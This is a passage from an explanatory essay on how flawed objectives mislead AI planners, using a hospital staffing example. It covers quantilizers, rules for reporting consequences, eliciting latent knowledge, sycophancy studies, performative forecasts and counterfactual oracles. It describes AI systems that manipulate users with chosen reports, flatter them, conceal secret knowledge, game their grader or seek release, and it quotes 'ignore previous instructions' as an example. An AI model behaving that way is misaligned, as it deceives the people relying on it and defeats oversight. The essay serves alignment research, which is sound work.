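The theorem's condition is that this set is always compact, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any level u, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true for any search method that pushes the proxy towards its maximum.

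The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, the theorem applies under some further technical assumptions. For example, patients gain a lot from the first minutes cut from a two-hour wait but almost nothing from the last seconds cut from a short one. But if the planner can only move existing staff between shifts, thoroughness cannot fall very far, and the theorem doesn't imply a disaster.

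Holding every omitted attribute constant is one remedy that works in the model, because any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, since the program would have to avoid changing a large and unknown set of things.

In another version of the model, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the program might immediately sacrifice an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the person does best to switch it off before it starts. An efficient program, however, gives up omitted attributes only to gain more of the ones in the proxy. Small enough changes by such a program are guaranteed to help if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time and these are strictly more sensitive than the rest. The person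 has to update the proxy before the situation has changed much.

This supports Karnofsky's view that complex plans need feedback along the way. A hospital could try new shifts for a week, look at the results and revise the objective. The guarantee does not help with a plan whose largest step is irreversible.

An objective can also go wrong by giving a little credit for reaching an instrumental goal, one that matters only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns M points, but the system then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If the proxy objective gives M/20 points for every moment at the instrumental goal, the system earns a higher average by staying there permanently.

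Suppose the hospital's objective gives 100 points for treating a patient on a ward, and each patient occupies a bed for 50 hours, so treatment earns 2 points an hour per bed. The objective also gives 5 points an hour for each empty bed, even though empty beds are useful only because patients can use them. The highest-scoring plan therefore keeps the beds empty. If each patient needed a bed for only 10 hours, treatment would earn 10 points an hour and the same error would do no damage. This suggests that a small error is most dangerous when the real goal takes a long time to achieve and the means to it can earn points continuously.

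### Drawing from the top tenth

These results describe what happens when a program optimises a flawed objective as far as it can, so one response is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works on this approach, including work on the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at MIRI. As an example of the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's idea, describes a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

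A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives every plan a probability, such as the chance that a competent manager would propose it. It ranks the plans by score and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then draws one of the kept plans with probability proportional to D. With q = 1 it imitates the manager, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the plans that the manager might propose.

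The safety guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which is never less than zero. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so drawing from them alone multiplies the probability of each by 1/q. Every other plan's probability falls to zero. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing plan a, then for every plan

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

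Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution. The proof makes no assumption about the objective and doesn't require anyone to know which plans are harmful or why.

Suppose that 1% of the hospital's possible plans cheat, meaning that they improve the measured wait without helping patients, and that these plans score higher than all the honest ones. A planner that drafts 1,000 plans at random and picks the best will pick a cheat unless every draft is honest. The chance of a cheat is

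1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

A quantilizer with q = 10% picks a cheat only 10% of the time, because it keeps the top 10% of plans and cheats make up 1% of all plans. To see how much quality this loses, suppose the time saved by honest plans is spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a cheat | Average minutes saved if the plan is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10.0 |
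| 50% | 2% | 15.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 19.1 |
| 2% | 50% | 19.9 |
| 1% | 100% | none are honest |

Narrowing the choice from the top half to the top tenth saves another four minutes but makes a cheat five times as likely. Narrowing it further saves less than one more minute. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that developers can set the percentage according to how much risk they will accept.

Drafting fewer plans has a similar effect. A planner that takes the best of n independent drafts is at most n times as likely to choose any given plan as it would be with a single draft. With 10 drafts, the hospital would get a cheat 9.6% of the time, almost the same as with the top tenth. Keeping the top tenth is like halving the list a little more than three times and keeping the better half each time, while picking the single best of a trillion equally likely rotas takes forty halvings.

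The guarantee weakens with repeated use. If the hospital asks ten separate questions and each answer has a 10% chance of being a cheat, the chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Building one plan in stages weakens the guarantee further. If the quantilizer draws from the top tenth at each of three stages, some complete plans can become 1,000 times as likely as they were in the base distribution. The quantilizer should therefore draw a whole plan at once.

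The biggest drawback of quantilizers is that they do poorly on hard goals, because the inequality that limits harmful plans also limits excellent ones. If a competent researcher would propose a cure for some disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 10% finds it at most ten times in a million. Setting q to one in a million could make the cure likely, but the bound would then also allow a millionfold increase in harm. Quantilizers suit tasks like improving on the rota a hospital's managers usually write, but they are much less suitable for Karnofsky's planner, which is supposed to outdo human experts on nearly any subject.

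### Choosing the base distribution

The guarantee compares the quantilizer with its base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is itself dangerous. Giving equal probability to every plan anyone could write down would be a poor choice of base distribution, because almost all of those plans are nonsense and, if Bensinger is right, most of those that achieve a hard goal are dangerous.

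Human behaviour is a better starting point. *When to use quantilization* argues that people who write an objective may forget some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Harms missing from the objective should therefore be rare in what people do. Without some assumption of this kind, no method can guarantee good performance.

No hospital has thousands of its managers' staffing plans on file, so a developer would need a model that imitates managers. A language model could draft the plans, but reinforcement learning may make cheats more common in its drafts than in managers' plans. A developer could instead use a version of the model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning, though its drafts would be weaker.

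People's own plans may not be safe enough either. If a hospital has long paid its managers according to how long patients wait after registration, perhaps one plan in ten already relies on registering patients late. A quantilizer with q = 10% that scores plans by the same measure could then choose one of those plans every time.

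## Making "describe the consequences to the user" precise

The report is the manager's main protection when the search produces a bad plan. In Karnofsky's program, the single line `report(best_action)` displays the report. Whoever writes that function needs a rule for choosing among the many reports the planner could give on the same plan, but the phrase "describe the consequences to the user" does not contain one.

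### Four candidate rules

Karnofsky chose a fixed routine for printing the plan. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he specified that no utility function should drive this routine or the one that answers the user's questions about the plan. The second routine would look up the AI's probabilities. Neither routine contains a model of the reader, so neither can choose words to influence them.

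The other three candidates give each possible report r a score, and the planner displays the report that scores highest:

match(r) = −(distance between the user's beliefs after reading r and reality)

approval(r) = the rating that the user gives r

goodness(r) = U(what happens after the user reads r)

where U is the rule that scores outcomes. The first of these is Yudkowsky's attempt to say what the planner's task would be in mathematics. His English version is to "increase the correspondence between the user's belief about relevant consequences and reality", and he thought it sounded much less safe than "show someone a plan". To maximise this score, a program has to model both the user and the world, predict how well the user's picture would fit the world after each possible explanation, and pick an explanation on that basis. A program built to manipulate the user would make the same predictions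 and aim them at a different target.

Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could avoid these problems. He suspected that Karnofsky imagined the AI as a container of thoughts that a simple function could expose. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has rated by formula. A fixed routine can print the tree, but nobody would learn anything from it. Yudkowsky allowed that developers might build a superhuman planner whose reasoning a program could translate without taking into account what people understand, but he expected this to be hard at the least.

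A commenter, Viliam Bur, gave an example of how the scored rules can go wrong. In Yudkowsky's simplified version, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner answers that there is no way, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will believe the report and commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

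This answer scores perfectly on match, because the patient expected to die soon and did. It also scores perfectly on goodness if U counts only the disease and the cost. A better U would rule it out, but a planner that maximises goodness still has no reason to be truthful. It might tell a frightened patient that an operation carries no risk, because patients who believe this agree to the operation. A planner that maximises approval would avoid the grim forecast and tell patients whatever they like to hear. Yudkowsky adds that a planner scored on how happy the human is would be under pressure to persuade people to take drugs.

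A fixed routine would never select the forecast for its effect on the patient, but it can still leave out something the patient needs to know. If the template has columns only for whether the disease is gone and for the cost, the cheapest entry might be a poison, and the table would not show that it kills the patient.

Bur's example requires a planner that chooses its answer partly for its effects. Karnofsky's pseudocode scores the actions first and then calls `report`, so the example does not apply to it as written. It would apply if someone replaced the fixed `report` routine with one that scores possible reports. A developer might then compare the patient's beliefs with a forecast that leaves out the report's own influence, though this takes a special kind of training.

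### Two true reports on Plan B

The rules also disagree when every candidate report is true. Plan B, which registers patients later, allows at least two true reports:

- The short report reads: "The wait after registration falls from 60 minutes to 20."
- The full report adds: "The queue at the door grows from 20 minutes to 65, so the total wait rises from 80 minutes to 85."

A manager who reads only the short report will probably assume that the door queue stays at 20 minutes and that the total wait falls to 40, which is 45 minutes below the true total of 85. The full report avoids this error, so it does better on Match if Match covers the total wait. If Match covers only the wait after registration, the two reports tie, because both leave the manager with the correct figure of 20 minutes.

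Goodness depends on what the manager does next. Suppose the manager adopts Plan B 90% of the time after the short report and 10% of the time after the full one, and otherwise changes nothing. The short report then leads to an expected total wait of 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 80 = 84.5 minutes. The table adds a third report, a false warning that Plan B would double the total wait, after which the manager never adopts the plan.

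| Report | Chance of adopting Plan B | Expected wait after registration | Expected total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, true | 90% | 24 | 84.5 |
| Full, true | 10% | 56 | 80.5 |
| False warning | 0% | 60 | 80.0 |

If U counts minutes from registration, the planner displays the short report. If someone corrects U to count from arrival, the full report scores four minutes better than the short one, but the false warning scores half a minute better still, so improving the objective for the plan does not make the report honest.

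| Rule for the report | Preferred report |
|---|---|
| Fixed printing routine | Whichever the template produces |
| Match, on the wait after registration | Neither |
| Match, on the total wait | Full |
| Approval | Probably short, since it sounds like what the manager asked for |
| Goodness, with U counting from registration | Short |
| Goodness, with U counting from arrival | Full, unless false reports are allowed |

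Match on the total wait is the only rule here that rewards the full report for informing the manager, and it does so only because someone put the total wait on the list of things the manager should be right about. In Yudkowsky's formulation, the word "relevant" picks out what the user should be right about.

### Which consequences to mention

Yudkowsky gives the example of getting his grandmother out of a burning house. One plan destroys her music collection and another leaves it intact, but an AI that doesn't know people value music might not mention the difference. If asked to free up a large amount of computer storage, the same AI might propose overwriting everybody's music without listing that as an effect. A programmer could require it to report all changes to files, but then it is unclear whether that should include its own internal files. Every action has a huge number of consequences,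 so a user could never finish hearing all of them.

Even if a report is short and accurate, the planner must still choose which consequences to include. If a plan has 1,000 effects and the report has room for five, the planner can choose from more than eight trillion different sets of effects.

Yudkowsky states a condition that a good report must meet. The language of the report should not give the same description to two outcomes that people value very differently. If D(x) is the description of outcome x, then

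D(x) = D(y) should imply U(x) ≈ U(y).

The short report fails this condition because it would describe Plan B, with its total wait of 85 minutes, in the same words as a plan that cut the total to 40 by speeding up treatment. But to check the condition, a programmer needs U, which is what the user cares about. The programmer therefore still has to state the user's goal, in the part of the program that was supposed to protect the user from a badly stated goal.

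Karnofsky answered, as he did about sense data, that ordinary software already solves such problems. He would learn nothing from a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map shows him where the directions lead and much of the reasoning behind them. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so anyone would have trouble working out why it recommended a given film. Karnofsky's intuition was that the winning team must have had good interfaces for that purpose and used them to improve the program, but neither of them checked. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this would account for perhaps 30% of the total difficulty.

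Karnofsky's answer works for a narrow planner. Drivers care about a few things, such as time, distance and tolls, and the designers of a route map can learn what they are by asking. A hospital can do the same and fix a template in advance that covers total wait, deaths, staff hours and cost. Nobody can write such a template in advance for a planner that takes requests on nearly any subject. Karnofsky's question-answering routine helps with this only if the manager thinks to ask about the door.

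Language models have made the selection problem easier than it looked in 2012. A current model is trained on a lot of text about grandmothers and their possessions, and would very likely mention the music. It can list relevant effects for almost any plan, and people can then correct the list.

A recent experiment gives some idea of how match works as a practical objective. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KnowledgeGain*, score a science news article by what its readers learn from it. Readers answer a set of questions before and after reading, and the article's score is

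gain = share correct after − share correct before.

In their first study, 30 students read about 30 research topics and answered six questions on each. They got about 80% right after reading a news article, 75% after reading the paper's abstract, and 49% after reading a post on X. The researchers then used the score to select training data for a program that writes such articles. People who read its articles gained 78% of the marks they had been missing, compared with 72% for the strongest comparison program. The difference in raw gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

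Testing real readers is slow, so Soós and colleagues chose the training articles with a simulated reader, a language model playing a student. At first it answered correctly far more often than real students and never said "I do not know". Giving it a limited memory and a way to express doubt brought its overall results close to people's, but it still did not reliably predict how much people would learn on a particular topic. A planner that scores reports by match also needs a model of its user. These results suggest that a language model will overestimate how much a busy manager takes in unless somebody calibrates it against real managers.

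Soós and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the question set, and that optimising for the score could favour answerable facts over nuance and scientific caution. In the hospital example, the short report would get full marks on six questions about the wait after registration.

### Getting a model to report what it predicts

Suppose the hospital has settled the list of questions, and one of them is how long patients will wait in total under Plan B. The answer still has to come from the world model's predictions. If that model is a neural network, its predictions are spread over millions of internal numbers, and something has to translate them into English. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to do this honestly.

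*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that operates the devices in a vault to protect a diamond, while a camera records the room. The AI's predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still show a diamond. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report what it internally predicts, not what a person would find believable.

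The obvious method is to attach a second output, the reporter, to the same network. Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the right answer, and hope that it will go on answering honestly in cases that people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's internal picture of the situation and converts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and works out whether it is inside the vault.
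- The human simulator takes only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

In the hospital example, suppose the predictor forecasts what the waiting-time screen will show, and the screen counts from registration. Under Plan B, the screen will show 20 minutes. A person looking at it would add the usual 20-minute wait at the door, so the human simulator answers "40 minutes". The direct translator uses the predictor's representation of the people standing outside and answers "85 minutes".

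The two reporters agree wherever people can tell what is happening, and the training data contains only those cases. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training that rewards agreement with the labels would then favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 questions and get 10 wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while the human simulator can match all 1,000 because it predicts the mistakes too.

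Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two. They used a kind of game in which one player proposes a method and the other describes a situation, however unlikely, where it fails.

In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result. The operator knows which of a hundred software flaws the plan exploited, while an observer might not think of that one. A reporter that simulates the observer would get these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates a very thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would get them right but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

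Another proposal uses AI assistants to teach people what the predictor has learned. This may take far more resources than training the predictor did. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. A third proposal would have people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the video best. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". The pointers problem would then recur within the report, and people could no longer label the data.

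These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They consider it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a network to answer, since the predictor has already modeled the situation. They still want a method that works in the worst case, because one that works on today's systems might fail just when people can no longer check the answers.

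### Attempts since 2021

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards a clear understanding of why it is hard. Since then researchers have made practical progress on models that contain information missing from their outputs, but no method has overcome the worst-case objection.

Much of this work examines activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments on "quirky" models, in which a simple classifier trained on the activations could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions in English about another model's activations. The researchers tested this method on models that others had trained to keep a secret and deny having it. It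 beat every other method that uses the model's internals, and on two of the three tasks it matched or beat the best methods that rely only on questioning the model.

Asking questions can also work well. Some Qwen3 models have correct information about politically sensitive topics, but their training leads them to conceal it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses these models as a more realistic test than a secret planted by researchers. It reports that three techniques recovered the most facts: writing the opening words of the model's answer for it, putting examples in the prompt, and further training on honesty.

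Another approach uses no human labels, so there are no human mistakes to imitate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model finds easy to predict from one another. On a task where the model outperformed people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct answers, while human labellers reached 60%. The method fails when the concept the developers want is not prominent in the model. For example, when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method had no way to discover this.

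In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods, along with others that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will answer hard ones well. One task was to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. Adding to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. On statements by politicians and others, nearly every method tracked the statement's political leaning, even when the model was prompted to judge whether the statement was true.

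The finding about agreement is close to what Christiano and colleagues feared. The model represented what somebody believes more prominently than what is true, and the methods picked up the belief. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models, which are well behind today's best, so the size of the effect may have changed. Their other warning does not depend on the model. People need these methods most where they have no correct answers to compare with, so a failure there can go unnoticed.

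Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that human feedback will be flawed and tell the model how it is flawed. In their experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It received 1 point for catching a wrong answer and s points for wrongly accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. When s was above 1, flattering the user scored higher than telling the truth. Each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level that had never appeared in training.

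The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained on the same rewards without the descriptions. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond to the description, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as before. Harris and colleagues present this as a small first test. The method also requires developers to know how their evaluators go wrong, which they do for sums they set themselves. To use it, the hospital would have to know which reports mislead its manager.

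### What happens when people reward approval

A human simulator gives the answer that a person would believe. Approval rewards something slightly different, the answer that a person would like. The result is usually called sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. There is far more evidence of sycophancy than of human simulation, because developers have trained language models on people's ratings for years. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters frequently preferred sycophantic answers to truthful corrections, and that models trained on those ratings did too.

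*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did. One source of test cases was a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

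In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship after a single exchange with a sycophantic model. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Approval was therefore higher where match was lower, at least to the extent that the Reddit community was right about who was at fault.

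Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that the team made the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same, and that this made no difference to the results (ScienceAlert, *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*). A hospital therefore could not fix the short report by rewriting it in dry official language, because the missing sentence about the door would still mislead the manager.

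These were personal quarrels in which people's self-image was at stake, so a staffing plan may be different. But sycophancy also affects questions of fact. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7%, they abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user disagreed. If the hospital's manager proposed late registration and asks the planner to assess it, the planner is under pressure both to protect the manager's self-image and to agree with the manager about the facts.

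Developers have been trying to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, an episode mentioned in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026). It is hard to tell how well developers have succeeded, because the tests measure different things. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two benchmarks ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with users' factual claims and the least sycophantic on a test of flattery and validation. A hospital that wanted to check its planner would have to test the planner's reports on staffing plans, since a model that scores well on one benchmark can still do badly on the other.

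### Reports that people can check

Developers could try to avoid these problems by requiring every plan to come with an explanation that the user can follow. Yudkowsky expected people to try this after the first dozen answers they had to take on faith. His example is a DNA sequence that, according to the planner, produces a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can verify by hand that the protein will fold as predicted. If the objective rewards plans that users understand, the planner has to predict what users will make of its explanations, and developers again have to choose among match, approval and goodness. Users may also think they understand an explanation when they do not. Canavan and colleagues cite a finding that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate.

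In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get school maths problems right made its solutions harder to check for people with little time. They then trained three models together: a small verifier that learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, a "helpful" prover rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover rewarded for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the models on human judgements of clarity. However, the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone.

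This gives `report` a formal objective that does not rely on approval. The planner earns points when its answer is right and a weaker checker can confirm it. But the training needs an answer key, which exists for maths problems and not for staffing plans. The same experiment also produced a sneaky prover that was good at misleading people, whose accuracy fell when they checked its solutions. The two provers differed only in whether the reward required a correct answer, so a developer who gets the answer key wrong is partly training the sneaky one.

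Some good plans may have no short explanation, so a rule that every plan must be easy to check would exclude the cancer protein along with fraudulent plans. People can sometimes test a plan they cannot easily check. A laboratory can make the protein and test it without understanding why it folds as it does, and a hospital can try late registration for a week while someone counts the people at the door. These tests do not depend on whether the report is truthful, but they work only for plans that people can try on a small scale and then undo.

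## Training a predictor with no stake in how its answers are used

A published forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose a hospital asks its planner how likely the maternity department is to close this year, and publishes the answer. If the published chance is under 50%, staff stay and the department has a 20% chance of closing. If it is 50% or higher, staff leave for more secure jobs and the department has a 95% chance of closing.

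Both 0.20 and 0.95 are self-consistent forecasts, because each is still correct once people have read it. Developers often grade a forecaster by its squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where closure counts as 1 and survival as 0. If the hospital publishes p and the department then closes with probability c, the expected error is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p².

| Published chance | Actual chance of closure | Expected squared error |
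|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A planner rewarded for accuracy therefore announces 95%, and the department usually closes. The forecast is true, and the planner can make it without any preference about maternity care. For a self-consistent forecast, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is smallest when the outcome is nearly certain. The planner therefore earns the most reward by forecasting whichever outcome its forecast can make most predictable. Yudkowsky's match rule, which scores a report by how well the user's beliefs fit reality, would favour the same announcement.

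### Scoring rules when forecasts have effects

*Performative Prediction*, a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studied this problem in machine learning. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it predicts. The paper calls a prediction performatively optimal if it has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence, and performatively stable if it best fits the outcomes it produces. In the maternity example, both 0.20 and 0.95 are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

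Forecasters are usually graded with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives them the best expected score when they report what they believe. Examples are squared error and the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers also use the logarithmic rule to train language models on text. These rules assume that the forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites an explicit statement of that assumption from 1956.

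Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, worked out what happens without it. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the actual probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

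Three forecasts are self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under squared error, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected error of 0.09, and the 60% forecast has 0.24. But the AI can do better than all three by announcing that a run is certain. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, and the expected error falls to 0.054. The rule therefore rewards a forecast that is both false and harmful. The maternity forecaster had no reason to exaggerate like this, because going from 95% to 100% would not have changed what anyone did.

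Oesterheld and colleagues show that exaggeration is the normal case. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single self-consistent forecast where some other forecast scores higher. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-consistent unless it is an extreme one that rules some outcome out. They also limit how inaccurate it can be:

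|p − f(p)| ≤ L × M / γ,

where L is the most that the actual probability can move for each unit of change in the forecast. The other two numbers describe the curve that gives an honest forecaster's expected score at each level of belief: M is its greatest slope and γ its least curvature. For yes-or-no questions with limited influence, a designer can choose a rule that makes the bound as small as desired. With three or more outcomes this is impossible. In their simulations with squared error, forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no predictions that avoids it.

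Some training methods lead to self-consistent forecasts, such as repeatedly refitting a forecast to the latest outcomes as if it had not influenced them. But the final forecast depends on the initial one. A maternity forecast that begins at 30% settles at 20%, and one that begins at 60% settles at 95%. Better scoring can make a forecaster honest, but it does not determine which of the two honest forecasts the forecaster gives, and one of them leads to the department closing.

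### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose removing the reward for influence. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it and so bring it the highest possible reward.

Their counterfactual oracle gives its answer before anyone knows whether people will see it. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the event and grades the hidden answer. The reward is

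R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle is graded only when it has no readers. Its best strategy is to report the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the report.

Suppose the maternity department closes 20% of the time when the hospital publishes no forecast. An erasure hides the oracle's answer, so the department still closes 20% of the time even if that answer is 95%. Answering 95% then has an expected error of 0.72 instead of 0.0475, so the oracle answers 20%.

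The design also suits warnings. If a planner forecasts a dangerous queue and the manager adds staff in time, the forecast turns out wrong, so ordinary scoring penalises a warning that worked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a risk should ideally prevent what it predicts. A counterfactual oracle can give such a forecast without lowering its score.

### What the counterfactual oracle gives up

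The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so its prediction may be wrong once the user sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. When people did see it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

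For a company that would have made a profit of 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Even a network that has learned the hidden profits perfectly has an average squared error of about 19 on published forecasts for the 26 companies.

The oracle also learns only from erasures. If the hospital hides one answer in 100, only that answer is graded, and the hospital must do without it even if the matter is urgent. The hospital cannot simply ask a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

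Grading requires somebody to measure the outcome, which is awkward for a planner. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, if the hospital asks how long patients would wait under Plan B, it has to adopt Plan B whenever the answer is hidden. It could do that for a week of shifts, but not for a plan it can never undo. The automatic grader must also be secure against manipulation.

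*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the world model that the system uses for planning, so real users never lose an answer. The result then depends on how well that model predicts what would happen without the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is scored on answers that people read, but it can choose those answers only from a short list known or believed to be safe. It could safely choose between Plan A and Plan B. But picking one of a trillion rotas takes 40 bits of information, and a written explanation takes far more. Splitting the answer among several oracles makes the design dangerous again, because each oracle might give a harmless part of a harmful message.

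### How Scientist AI records what people say

The counterfactual oracle still maximises a reward, and would exploit any flaw that let it influence its grade. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a design meant to produce a predictor that never acquires a preference about outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

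Bengio and colleagues would convert all training text into two kinds of record before training the Predictor. This step, which they call contextualisation, is meant to keep the Predictor from picking up people's goals along with their words. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication record contains what a named source said, with the place and date.

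The hospital's data might include the factual record "The sensor at the door counted 212 arrivals on 3 March" and the communication record "The hospital's press release of 4 March claimed that waits had fallen". The second record is true even if waits rose. "Waits had fallen" is a latent statement, one that nobody has observed directly, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is.

Training forces the Predictor to consider, for each recorded claim, that someone may have made it because it is true. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favor true facts as explanations because one fact can account for many records, though they present this as an assumption that needs testing. For example, a real fall in waiting times would explain a press release announcing it, a shorter queue at the door and a drop in complaints.

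The system would treat even a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained to imitate the text would start repeating the claim, while a model trained on contextualised text would learn more about the people who make it.

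### The Bayesian target

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follows from updating initial beliefs on evidence:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

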